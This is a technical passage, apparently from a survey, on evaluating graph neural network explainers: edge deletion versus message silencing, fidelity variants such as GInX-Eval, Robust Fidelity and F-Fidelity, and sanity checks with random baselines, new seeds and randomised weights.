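Many users never choose between deleting and silencing an edge, because their software sets the method. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, the layer computes each message and then multiplies it by the explainer's edge mask, so a weight of 0 silences the edge. The library's fidelity score, in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, also keeps the full list of edges. It applies the mask for Fid- and one minus the mask for Fid+, and records only whether the predicted class changes.

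The same library can also delete edges. The GCN layer in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv* accepts edge weights as input and sums them to compute the degrees, so an input weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge. Running the GNN on the extracted explanatory subgraph also deletes the other edges. A user who checks the library's fidelity score this way may get a different number without having made a mistake.

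Some explainers delete edges. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) recomputes the node degrees after every removal, so the edges it finds flip the class when deleted but might not when silenced. The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues probably mixes the two operations, and the choice between them matters for the GCNs and GATs it tests. Its pseudocode removes edges one at a time, but its library builds on PyTorch Geometric, where GNNExplainer learns its mask by silencing edges.

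Amara and colleagues compared explainers under "soft" removal, which sets edge weights to zero, and "hard" removal, which deletes edges and also reduces the number of nodes. The three best explainers differed between the two on every dataset except Benzene. Recomputed coefficients can't be the only reason, because on the two synthetic datasets they used only a GIN, for which deletion and silencing should agree. The difference there probably comes from the missing nodes. Whether to keep isolated nodes in the graph is therefore a separate choice, and it matters in graph classification because the GNN pools over all nodes.

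### Crossing two rankings with two tests

An explainer also changes edge weights while it computes its scores, so the choice of operation arises both in building the ranking and in testing it. Di Mauro and colleagues designed an experiment to check whether a ranking performs better when the two operations match.

The experiments used nine graph classification datasets. Four are synthetic, including BA-2Motifs and a new task, Synth-Dist, in which the GNN has to tell whether two house motifs are close together. Four contain molecules, and the ninth, Reddit-Binary, contains online discussions. GINs and GCNs were trained on all nine datasets, and GATv2 models on the four molecular ones. For each of these 22 combinations of architecture and dataset, ten models were trained from different random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. Up to 50 test graphs were explained per model.

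Each graph got two rankings, both from integrated gradients. For the deletion ranking, the edge weights enter the GNN before it computes degrees or attention, so lowering one weight also changes the coefficients of other edges. For the silencing ranking, the weights multiply the finished messages. Di Mauro and colleagues then tested each ranking under both operations. F is the area under the curve of the fall in the logit, up to 50% of the arcs, and two comparisons show whether matching helps:

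C(del) = F(deletion ranking, deletion test) − F(silencing ranking, deletion test),

C(sil) = F(silencing ranking, silencing test) − F(deletion ranking, silencing test).

Each difference is positive if the ranking built with the test's own operation has the larger area. Their sum, D, is the interaction between the operation used to build the ranking and the one used to test it. Because the curves cover half of the arcs, D also equals the extra fall in the logit from using the matching ranking, averaged along the curves and over the two tests.

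The GINs served as a control. The two tests should agree on them exactly, and the largest difference in area was below 0.00001. Di Mauro and colleagues left out the GCN and GATv2 models for the toxicity dataset Tox21, which had learned almost nothing. The other 11 combinations gave these results:

| Dataset | GNN | C(del) | C(sil) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |
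| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
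| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in each of those it was positive for all ten seeds. In nine of the ten, each ranking had the larger area when tested with its own operation. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking did better under both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the average D was not clearly different from zero, but D varied with depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

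A ranking is expected to do well under the operation that produced it, because integrated gradients divide up the total effect of that operation. The experiment therefore doesn't show which ranking is the better explanation, and Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that it does. But it shows that one explainer can beat another just because the evaluator removes edges the way that explainer does. The advantage can be large. On average, the matching ranking lowered the class probability by an extra 0.25 on Mutagenicity with a GCN and by an extra 0.06 on MUTAG with GATv2.

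The evidence covers only graph classification and, for attention, only molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues also changed the datasets and switched the main output to the logit after discarding an earlier run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds the same underlying problem in language models, where an explanation's score depends on how researchers remove the parts outside it.

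### Weaker results for GNNExplainer

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of GNNExplainer. PyTorch Geometric's version silences messages, while the other applied the mask before the GNN computed degrees or attention. Each version did better under its own operation in only four of the 11 combinations. On BA-MultiShapes, each did better under the other's operation.

The version built for deletion had a clear advantage under deletion in nine combinations, but PyTorch Geometric's version had a clear advantage under silencing in only five. Applying the mask earlier may therefore give GNNExplainer a higher score when it is tested by deletion. These results are exploratory because restarts of GNNExplainer on the same graph often give different results.

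A simpler check is to keep PyTorch Geometric's edge ranking fixed and change only the test (silencing or deletion). The area under the logit curve differed clearly between the two tests in seven of the 11 combinations. It was larger under silencing in five and under deletion in two, so neither test consistently gives a larger area.

### Logit, margin or probability

The verdict also depends on which output one measures. The margin compares the logit z(c) with the logits of all other classes:

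margin = z(c) − log Σ e^z(k), summed over the other classes k.

With two classes, this is the difference between the two logits. The probability of class c is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)).

Suppose the logits for two classes are 3 and 1, and removing an edge changes them to 2 and −1. The edge favoured the second class, because removing it raises the first class's margin from 2 to 3 and its probability from 0.881 to 0.953. Judging by the first class's logit alone, which falls by 1, the edge would seem to support the first class.

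The margin and the probability always move in the same direction for a single removal, but their averages over many graphs can move in opposite directions. If the margin falls from 8 to 5, the probability barely changes (from 0.9997 to 0.993), but a fall of the same size from 1 to −2 lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.119. The average change in probability therefore depends mostly on graphs where the GNN was unsure or the removal brought it close to changing its answer.

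Di Mauro and colleagues measured all three outputs in the same runs of the integrated gradients experiment.

| Combinations out of 11 | Logit | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive interaction | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Each ranking better under its own operation | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The totals are similar but come from different combinations. On SPMotif, the interaction was clearly positive only on the logit. On BA-2Motifs, it was −0.54 on the margin and 0.04, clearly above zero, on the probability.

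Which explainer scores better can also depend on the output measured. Di Mauro and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX under deletion, removing the same number of arcs for both. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, removing GNNExplainer's arcs flipped the class 7.24 percentage points more often and lowered the probability by 0.03 more than removing SubgraphX's. There was no clear difference in the logit or the margin.

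The margin is usually the best choice for explaining why the GNN predicted one class rather than another, because it accounts for the other classes and does not flatten out when the GNN is confident. The probability makes more sense when people act on the probability itself, for example when a bank reviews every transaction above a certain risk.

### One direction or both

An evaluator can remove one or both of an undirected edge's two arcs. Removing only the arc from u to v stops v from receiving u's message, but u still receives v's. When removal means deletion, a GCN also computes a lower degree for v but not for u. An undirected graph can't contain just one of the two arcs, so an evaluator testing the effect of a chemical bond or a friendship should remove both, as Lucic and colleagues do.

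For their main results, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed single arcs, each of which is one direction of an edge. When they instead added the two arcs' scores and removed whole edges, the interaction was positive and each ranking did better under its own operation in all 11 combinations. The change was clearest on BA-2Motifs, where D went from −0.263 to 0.332 (95% interval 0.177 to 0.488). The exception in the main results may therefore have come from removing single arcs. Breaking ties between arcs in 20 random orders didn't change the verdict for any combination.

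Single arcs are still useful for studying how information moves through a GNN, for example whether a hub influences its neighbours or they influence it. The explanation should then use arrows to show which direction each score refers to.

### What to report and how to choose

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which covers explanation methods for many kinds of models, identifies three choices behind any explanation based on removal: how to remove an input, which model output to examine and how to summarise the effects. For GNNs, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting four things with every fidelity score:

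- the operation, deletion or silencing;
- the output, such as the logit, margin or probability;
- the target class, which should stay the same after edges are gone;
- the unit, single arcs or whole edges.

Given the results of Amara and colleagues, a report should also state whether isolated nodes stay in the graph. Someone else could not reproduce the number from "We removed the top 20% of edges and the score fell by 0.4" alone.

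Whether to delete an edge or silence it depends on the question. Deletion suits questions about a different graph, such as whether a GNN would still flag a bank account if a certain transfer had never happened. The account would then have one fewer neighbour, and the GNN would compute its coefficients for that smaller neighbourhood. Silencing is better for questions about the computation on the actual graph, such as whether the GNN used the information that arrived through that transfer.

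The two questions can have different answers for the same edge. If the transfer's message is already zero, silencing the message changes nothing, but deleting the transfer can still change the prediction because the account's other messages then get more weight. An analyst should count this effect when asking whether the transfer mattered at all, but not when asking what information the GNN got from the other account.

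For a GIN that sums its messages, there is no need to choose between the two operations as long as the nodes stay in place. For other GNNs, if the question doesn't determine which operation to use, one can test every ranking under both, which doubles the number of runs. If the same explainer comes first both times, that conclusion doesn't depend on the operation. If the order changes, reporting both results is better than averaging them, because the operations address different questions and the average would answer neither.

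## Pruned graphs unlike the model's training data

Whether an evaluator deletes edges or blocks the messages sent along them, the GNN receives an input unlike its training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a nitro group, an explanation with only two edges, in a dataset whose molecules have about 30. The GNN learned to classify whole molecules, and nothing in its training determined what it should output for a fragment. If the output changes, the fragment may lack evidence that the GNN relied on, or the GNN may be unreliable on fragments. This difference between pruned graphs and training graphs, called distribution shift, affects both fidelity scores and the training of edge scorers.

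### How a correct explanation can get a bad score

Suppose every training molecule has 30 bonds, and the label depends on whether the molecule contains a nitro group. Let n be 1 if both nitrogen–oxygen bonds are present and 0 otherwise, and let b be the number of bonds. Training could produce either of these GNNs:

- GNN A: z = 4n − 2;
- GNN B: z = 4n + 0.2b − 8.

With 30 bonds the two formulas are identical, so they fit the training data equally well. Both GNNs assign a probability of 0.881 to a molecule with a nitro group. The table shows what happens when the explanation consists of the two nitro bonds and some of the other bonds.

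| Bonds kept | Probability from A | Fid- for A | Probability from B | Fid- for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.854 |

For GNN B, Fid- gets worse as the explanation shrinks, even though the two classes differ only in the nitro group. Fid+ is much less sensitive to the shift here, because computing it removes only two bonds. Fid+ is 0.762 for GNN A and 0.798 for GNN B. With a large explanation, Fid+ would be less reliable than Fid-, because removing the explanation would leave only a small fragment.

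B's poor Fid- accurately reflects its behaviour on fragments, where its output depends on the number of bonds. But every molecule in the data has the same number of bonds, so this number cannot explain why B puts two molecules in different classes.

Amara and colleagues demonstrated the effect on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids, and these motifs make up only 6.5% of the edges. When they removed the other edges first, the GNN's accuracy fell, although the motifs were still there. After they fine-tuned the GNN on the pruned graphs, its accuracy no longer fell, so the remaining edges contained enough information to classify the graphs. They also found that a GNN classified the fragments responsible for molecules' toxicity as non-toxic.

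Amara and colleagues also found that random edge scores had better fidelity than any explainer on BA-2Motifs, but this result is less convincing. They used the full mask for the random scores, in which nearly every edge has a nonzero weight, and cut the explainers' masks to ten edges. The random scores may have done well simply because they kept more of the graph.

A pruned graph can be unfamiliar to the model for reasons other than its size. Wang and colleagues illustrate RC-Explainer's drop in accuracy on photographed scenes with two failures. In a surfing scene, the edge "surfboard on water" was almost enough to recover the prediction, but RC-Explainer then added "footprint on sand", which shares no object with the first edge. A similar failure occurred in a street scene. Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to the disconnected pieces. This is plausible, but a footprint on sand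 may also be ordinary evidence for a different scene, and we can't tell from two examples which explanation is right.

### Why edge scorers learn from the wrong graphs

Distribution shift also affects explainers during training. PGExplainer and the other mask generators that Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023) survey in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* learn from the frozen GNN's outputs on masked graphs, so they learn from unreliable outputs if the GNN is unreliable on those graphs.

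For GNN B, if b is the sum of the edge weights, the two nitro bonds alone give a probability of 0.027. Adding weight to any other bond lowers the loss term −log p at a rate of 0.2(1 − p), which is initially 0.195. With a size penalty of 0.05, adding weight lowers the total loss until p reaches 0.75, at a total weight of 25.5. The best mask therefore puts 23.5 of its 25.5 units of weight on bonds unrelated to the class. Many of these bonds can reach a weight of 1 and tie with the nitro bonds, so the top two edges need not be the nitro group.

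Soft masks also alter the messages that pass through the graph. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran self-explaining GNNs on their own soft-masked explanations, and the scores of some edges changed. On BA-2Motifs, these were mostly edges outside the motif. They did not test post-hoc explainers, but a scorer that used embeddings from a masked graph would have the same problem. PGExplainer avoids this by taking its embeddings from the whole graph, although its loss still depends on masked graphs.

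### GInX-Eval: fine-tuning on pruned graphs

GInX-Eval, the fine-tuning test by Amara and colleagues mentioned earlier, addresses the measurement problem in four steps:

- Use the explainer to rank the edges of every training and test graph.
- Remove the top share t of the edges from each graph, for t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
- Fine-tune the GNN on the pruned training graphs.
- Measure its accuracy on the pruned test graphs and compute GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy(t).

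A high GInX score means that the fine-tuned GNN could not replace the information in the removed edges. A second score rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8.

A 0.3 drop in accuracy adds 0.3 to EdgeRank if it comes from removing the first 10% of the edges, but only 0.06 if it comes as the share removed rises from 80% to 90%.

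Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on BA-HouseGrid with three edge rankings. The correct ranking put the motif edges first, the inverse ranking put them last, and the third was random. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply after 10% of the edges were removed under the correct ranking, began to fall after 20% under the random one, and did not fall under the inverse one. GInX-Eval therefore put the three rankings in the right order.

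On every dataset with known explanations except Benzene, where the GNN detects benzene rings, the random ranking lowered accuracy about as much as the correct one. Amara and colleagues suggest that random removal hits a few motif edges, which is enough to damage the motif. The arithmetic supports this, since a house motif with six edges has only a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of staying intact if 20% of the edges are removed at random. A metric that gives perfect and random explanations similar scores is of little use for comparing explainers whose quality lies in between.

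GInX-Eval deletes edges because setting their weights to zero had a much smaller effect. On the mutagenicity data, removing 90% of the edges in the correct order lowered accuracy by 10% with zero weights and by 28% with deletion, according to one of the two figures the paper gives. The paper's GIN layer transforms an edge's weight and adds the result to the message instead of multiplying the message by the weight, so an edge with a weight of zero can still carry information. This may also partly explain why the paper's "soft" and "hard" removal ranked explainers differently, as described in the previous section.

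Every explainer needs its own fine-tuning at every value of t. On the mutagenicity data, one round took 67 seconds with a GIN, so ten values of t take about 11 minutes per explainer, or nearly an hour with all five random seeds.

### Robust Fidelity: removing a few edges at random

Zheng and colleagues keep the GNN fixed and make the pruned graphs more like the originals. With S as the explanation and E as all the edges, Robust Fidelity replaces the two standard measures with

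Fid+(α₁) = p(E) − average of p(E \ R), where R contains each edge of S with probability α₁;

Fid-(α₂) = p(E) − average of p(S ∪ R), where R contains each edge outside S with probability α₂.

Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary measures. Zheng and colleagues use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and average over 50 random samples. With these values, Fid- removes an average of 2.5 bonds instead of 25 for a five-edge explanation of a 30-bond molecule.

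For GNN B, the difference is large, as seen by comparing the correct explanation (the two nitro bonds) with an incorrect one (two ring bonds).

| Explanation | Ordinary Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|
| Two nitro bonds | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Two ring bonds | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Both explanations score almost equally badly on the ordinary measure, but the correct one scores clearly better on the robust measure because the nitro group can be removed at random under the incorrect one.

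To test their metrics, Zheng and colleagues started with the correct motif, removed up to 90% of its edges and added up to 90% of the other edges. They then calculated the rank correlation between each metric and the number of edits separating the explanation from the motif. A perfect Fid+ would always fall as the number of edits increased, giving a correlation of −1, and a perfect Fid- would always rise, giving a correlation of 1.

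| GNN and dataset | Ordinary Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Ordinary Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
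| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Robust Fidelity ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, and the ordinary measures did this much less often. In the eighth, a GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions ranked them in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this GIN generalises poorly. The GIN may also not rely on the whole grid, in which case the planted motif is the wrong standard and the metrics could be right.

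The correlations also compare explanations with the same share of added edges. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity rewards larger explanations, and their version still does.

Removing only a few edges also makes the test weaker. Suppose either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, and the explanation contains all four bonds. Removing the whole explanation changes the prediction. With α₁ = 0.1, each group loses a bond in 19% of the samples, but both do in only 3.6%, so the robust Fid+ would be less than 4% of the ordinary one even though the explanation is exactly right. Robust Fidelity is good at detecting edges that matter when most of the graph is intact, but bad at showing that several edges are necessary as a group.

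### F-Fidelity: random masks in training and testing

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine random removal with fine-tuning. They object to retraining on graphs pruned by the explainer, because the pattern of removals can reveal the class. An explainer might remove a triangle from every graph of one class and a square from every graph of the other. A GNN fine-tuned on these graphs could then learn to identify the class from the missing shape, and its accuracy would stay high however informative the removed edges were.

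F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a share β of each input. Since the choice doesn't depend on any explainer, the same copy can be used to test all of them. The evaluation then removes random parts of the input but never more than the copy encountered in fine-tuning. For a graph with M edges and an explanation of K edges, the numbers removed are

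- for Fid+: min(αK, βM) edges from the explanation;
- for Fid-: min(α(M − K), βM) edges from the rest.

Here α is the share removed in both cases, whereas α₂ in Robust Fidelity is the share kept. With the defaults of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, if a five-edge explanation is tested on a 30-edge molecule, the Fid+ test removes two of the five edges, after rounding down, and the Fid- test removes three of the other 25. A one-edge explanation always has a Fid+ of 0, because half an edge rounds down to none. This rounding matters for molecules but hardly affects images with thousands of pixels.

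Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text, but not on graphs. They took explanations from established methods and replaced a growing share of each with noise, so a good evaluation method should rank the noisiest explanation last. The table gives the rank correlation between the noise level and the scores, averaged over explanation sizes. ROAR, the image method that GInX-Eval builds on, retrains the model after removing the top-ranked pixels. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs, and Boiler contains sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults.

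| Test | Ideal | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+, CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −1 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fid+, CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Fid+, CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −1 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Fid-, Boiler, integrated gradients | 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in each of these tests, but a correlation of −0.26 is still poor. The standard is also uncertain, since adding noise makes an explanation worse only if it was good to begin with. On text, ordinary fidelity already ranked the explanations almost perfectly, so fine-tuning offered little benefit.

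F-Fidelity can also help in choosing K. Suppose five of a molecule's 30 edges matter equally, the rest matter less and the explainer ranks them correctly. Fid+ rises as K grows to 5, because more of the important edges are removed. From K = 6 onwards, the limit of three removals applies, and those three are spread over a set containing more and more unimportant edges, so Fid+ falls. Zheng and colleagues prove this pattern for rankings by Shapley value under idealised assumptions, including that the fine-tuned copy handles the removals correctly. On images where a digit filled 10% to 25% of the picture, the curves roughly showed the digit's size, though they bent gradually instead of sharply.

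### Realistic graphs for training scorers

Random removal makes the evaluation more reliable but does not help a scorer that has already learned from unrealistic graphs. In ProxyExplainer, a method from 2024, a scorer selects a soft subgraph, and a generator builds a proxy graph from that subgraph and newly generated surroundings. The frozen GNN then classifies the proxy instead of the subgraph alone. The generator learns to produce proxies that resemble the original graphs, while the scorer learns to select small subgraphs whose proxies keep the original prediction.

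For GNN B, a proxy with two nitro bonds and 28 generated bonds would restore a bond count typical of its training data, so the scorer would no longer benefit from selecting irrelevant bonds. However, the generator could add a nitro group that the explanation omits. The GNN would then still predict the right class, and the scorer would be rewarded for a bad explanation. To check for this, one can replace the selected subgraph with a random one and see whether the GNN still predicts the same class.

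Another approach adapts the GNN while the explanation shrinks. It alternates between lowering the weights of edges that seem unimportant and training the GNN on the weighted graphs, so that the next, slightly smaller graphs differ less from its training data. Shrinking the graph gradually should keep the GNN's outputs more reliable than cutting it from 30 bonds to five all at once.

However, adapting the GNN to pruned graphs can make an early mistake last. Suppose the original GNN relies on a ring, and most molecules with the ring also contain a nitro group. If an early round lowers the ring's weight, training can teach the GNN to use the nitro group instead. Later rounds would then correctly identify the nitro group as important to the adapted GNN, although the original GNN never used it.

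### Is a fine-tuned model still the model being explained?

GInX-Eval and F-Fidelity also change the GNN's parameters by fine-tuning it, so their scores apply to a different network from the one whose prediction needs explaining. Robust Fidelity and ProxyExplainer avoid this problem by leaving the GNN unchanged.

Amara and colleagues reply that fine-tuning is necessary to tell lost information from distribution shift. They also present GInX-Eval as a validation tool that takes too much computation for routine use. Their reply answers the objection only if the goal is to find which edges in the data are informative, rather than which edges the original GNN used. When they removed half of the edges at random from the mutagenicity graphs, the fine-tuned GNN still reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 91% on the intact graphs. The remaining edges evidently contained much of the same information,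 so even an explainer that found exactly the edges the original GNN used could get a low GInX score.

F-Fidelity handles this problem better because it removes fewer edges and does not tailor the fine-tuning to an explainer. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning barely changed a ResNet's accuracy on intact images, from 73.23% to 73.10%. With 10% of the pixels missing, the original model's accuracy was 41.81%, compared with 72.97% for the fine-tuned copy. Zheng and colleagues also report that the two models usually made the same predictions on intact images and that Grad-CAM highlighted similar regions for both.

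This evidence makes a drastic change unlikely, but it does not show that the copy works in the same way as the original. Two models with 73% accuracy could both be right on as few as 46% of the images, and even identical predictions can depend on different evidence. The heatmap comparison covers only a few pictures. One vision transformer also changed more than the other models, with its accuracy on intact images falling from 50.25% to 46.91%. Agreement with the original declined as β increased, so the copies that handle missing input best also agree least with the original.

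Anyone who uses F-Fidelity on a GNN should report how often the fine-tuned copy agrees with the original on the graphs being explained, and score only the graphs where they agree. Comparing the top K edges by gradient score in the two networks would also help. Fine-tuning the copy to match the original's outputs instead of the true labels would probably keep its predictions closer to the original's.

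For a GNN already in use, Robust Fidelity is the better starting point, along with ordinary Fid+ when several edges might substitute for one another. If the GNN is still in development, its developers can include graphs with randomly missing edges in the training data and deploy the resulting model. The objection then no longer applies, because the fidelity test uses the same network that makes the predictions.

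## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted

A good fidelity score doesn't show that an explanation depends on what the GNN learned. Random edges may score just as well, and a second run of the explainer may select different edges. Five checks can expose these problems. The first four need only the GNN, the explainer and some extra computation, and the fifth needs predictions with known causes.

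| Check | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | Delete edges in ranked order and in many random orders | The output falls no faster in ranked order |
| New seeds | Run the explainer several times on the same graph | The top K edges change from run to run |
| Random weights | Replace the GNN's trained weights with random ones and score the edges again | The ranking stays nearly the same |
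| Another class | Score the edges for a different class | The same edges come first for both classes |
| Known causes | Explain predictions whose causes are known | The explainer misses the edges that mattered |

### Random edges as a baseline

An explanation method can do little better than choosing edges at random. On one synthetic dataset mentioned earlier, removing the edges GNNExplainer chose lowered the probability barely more than removing random ones.

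Nerini and colleagues included a random baseline in their July 2026 benchmark, which covers eight explainers, ten tasks and about two million explanations. For each of five datasets, they trained two-layer GCNs and GATs on one node task and one edge task, and explained 100 predictions per task. Some were regression tasks, in which the GNN predicts a number, such as a film's average rating.

Their metric, Pertinence, compares two deletion curves over the first K deletions, where K is the ranking's Effective Compactness, the number of deletions that change the prediction (at most 100). If C(k) is the output after k deletions in ranked order and R(k) is the output after k deletions in a random order, then

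Pertinence = (number of k from 1 to K with C(k) < R(k)) / K,

averaged over 30 to 100 random orders. The table gives the results for edge rankings.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
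| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

In node classification, deleting edges in the order given by integrated gradients pushed the output below the random curve at 87% of the points. The figure was 54% for GNNExplainer and 43% for GraphMask.

A ranking can score below 0.5 without being worse than random, because the metric counts ties as failures. In the toy network from the first section, deleting the +3 edge changes the class, so K is 1 for the correct ranking. One random order in four also starts with the +3 edge and produces a tie, so the correct ranking scores only 0.75. A random ranking scores about 0.40 on average. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge the effect of ties, but they still advise users to reject any explanation that scores below 0.5. A safer baseline would be the average score of a few random rankings run through the same procedure.

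Pertinence also tests only what happens when the selected edges are deleted, not whether they are sufficient for the prediction. If either of two nitro groups is enough for a prediction, GNNExplainer may select only one. Deleting that group leaves the prediction unchanged, so the explanation may do no better than random deletion even though it is sufficient. Someone who needs a sufficient subgraph should instead keep only the top K edges and check whether they preserve the prediction better than K random edges do.

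This difference in aims may partly explain GNNExplainer's poor result. GNNExplainer and GraphMask both learn from gradients that pass through the GNN, which contradicts Nerini and colleagues' suggested explanation that the two methods have no access to the model's internals and rely on random perturbations. Another possible reason is that the benchmark required scores for node features as well as edges. GNNExplainer's feature rankings scored 0.90 in node classification, and learning the feature and edge masks together may have weakened the edge mask.

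The benchmark supports starting with signed gradients, but Nerini and colleagues excluded several of the main alternatives, including PGExplainer and SubgraphX, because they tested only methods that had an open-source licence and supported every task. Pertinence also counts how often the ranked curve is lower but not by how much, so a tiny advantage at every point gives a perfect score.

### New seeds and the two results for GNNExplainer

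Gradient methods return the same scores every time, but GNNExplainer starts from random values. Nerini and colleagues measured its stability by running it repeatedly on the same input and comparing the scores in pairs:

Stability = 1 − ‖s₁ − s₂‖/2,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two lists of edge scores, each scaled to length 1. GNNExplainer's edge scores had a stability of 0.96 in node classification, which sounds excellent. But Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarts of GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings. In a separate pilot, they could not certify that the ranking had converged even after 1,600 steps.

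Both findings can be true, because edge scores can be stable while their order is not. A stability of 0.96 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.997, but mask weights are all positive, so even unrelated masks can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose two runs independently give every edge a random weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.028. The two rankings are unrelated, but the stability is about 0.96. Nerini and colleagues describe a stability of 0 as completely random, but the lowest possible value for masks with no negative weights is 0.29.

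The experiments also differed in other ways.

| | Nerini and colleagues | Di Mauro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nodes and edges | Whole graphs |
| GNNs | Two-layer GCNs and GATs | GCNs and GATv2 models with two to five layers |
| What they compared | Scaled scores | Rankings |
| Feature scores | Required | Switched off |
| Repeats | 30 to 100 pairs of runs | Five restarts |

Graph size may matter too. DGL and PyG draw the starting values of GNNExplainer's mask with a standard deviation of √(2/n) for a graph of n nodes. This is 0.26 for a molecule with 30 atoms and 0.03 for the citation network Cora, which has 2,708 nodes. If the benchmark ran GNNExplainer on all of Cora, every run started from nearly the same mask, and some of the stability was real. Finding out how much would require computing both measures on the same masks.

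For a subgraph of K edges, the most useful measure is how many edges two runs have in common. With K = 10 and 30 edges to choose from, two random selections share 3.3 edges on average. The six or seven shared edges that *GNNX-BENCH* found for GNNExplainer may therefore be better than chance, but three or four of the ten edges still depend on the seed. A user can run the explainer five or ten times and mark the edges that appear in nearly every run. Agreement between runs does not show that those edges are correct, because a deterministic explainer makes the same mistakes every time.

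*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) compared the evaluation criteria of 19 earlier papers. Only two tested whether explanations stay consistent under changes such as a new random start, and three tested robustness to small changes in the graph.

### Random weights and other classes

If an explainer's scores reflect what the GNN learned, they should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones and the edges are scored again for the same graph and target class. A ranking that hardly changes must come mainly from the graph or the explainer's defaults. Researchers use this test on image classifiers, but Proszewska and Siddharth do not include it among the criteria they compared, and neither Nerini and colleagues nor Di Mauro and colleagues report it. How well the common GNN explainers would do on it is therefore an open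 question.

The two rankings can be somewhat similar even when the explainer works correctly. A GCN scales down messages between well-connected nodes whatever its weights are, so edges between nodes with few neighbours tend to matter more even before training. Ranking by absolute value can also hide a change in the weights. Suppose each message in the toy network is a neighbour's feature (3, 1, −1 or −2) multiplied by a single weight. Changing this weight from 1 to −0.5 changes the scores to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, which reverses the signed ranking but leaves the ranking by absolute value the same.

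It is therefore best to randomise the weights several times and also compare the random GNNs' rankings with one another. If the trained GNN's ranking differs from the random ones no more than they differ from each other, training has had no visible effect on the scores. PGExplainer needs a new scorer for each random GNN, as it does for a retrained one.

An easier check is to change the target class. In the toy network, the scores for the other class have the opposite signs, so the −2 edge replaces the +3 edge at the top of the signed ranking. An explainer that returns the same edges for both classes may be finding edges that affect the output in general, rather than evidence for a particular class.

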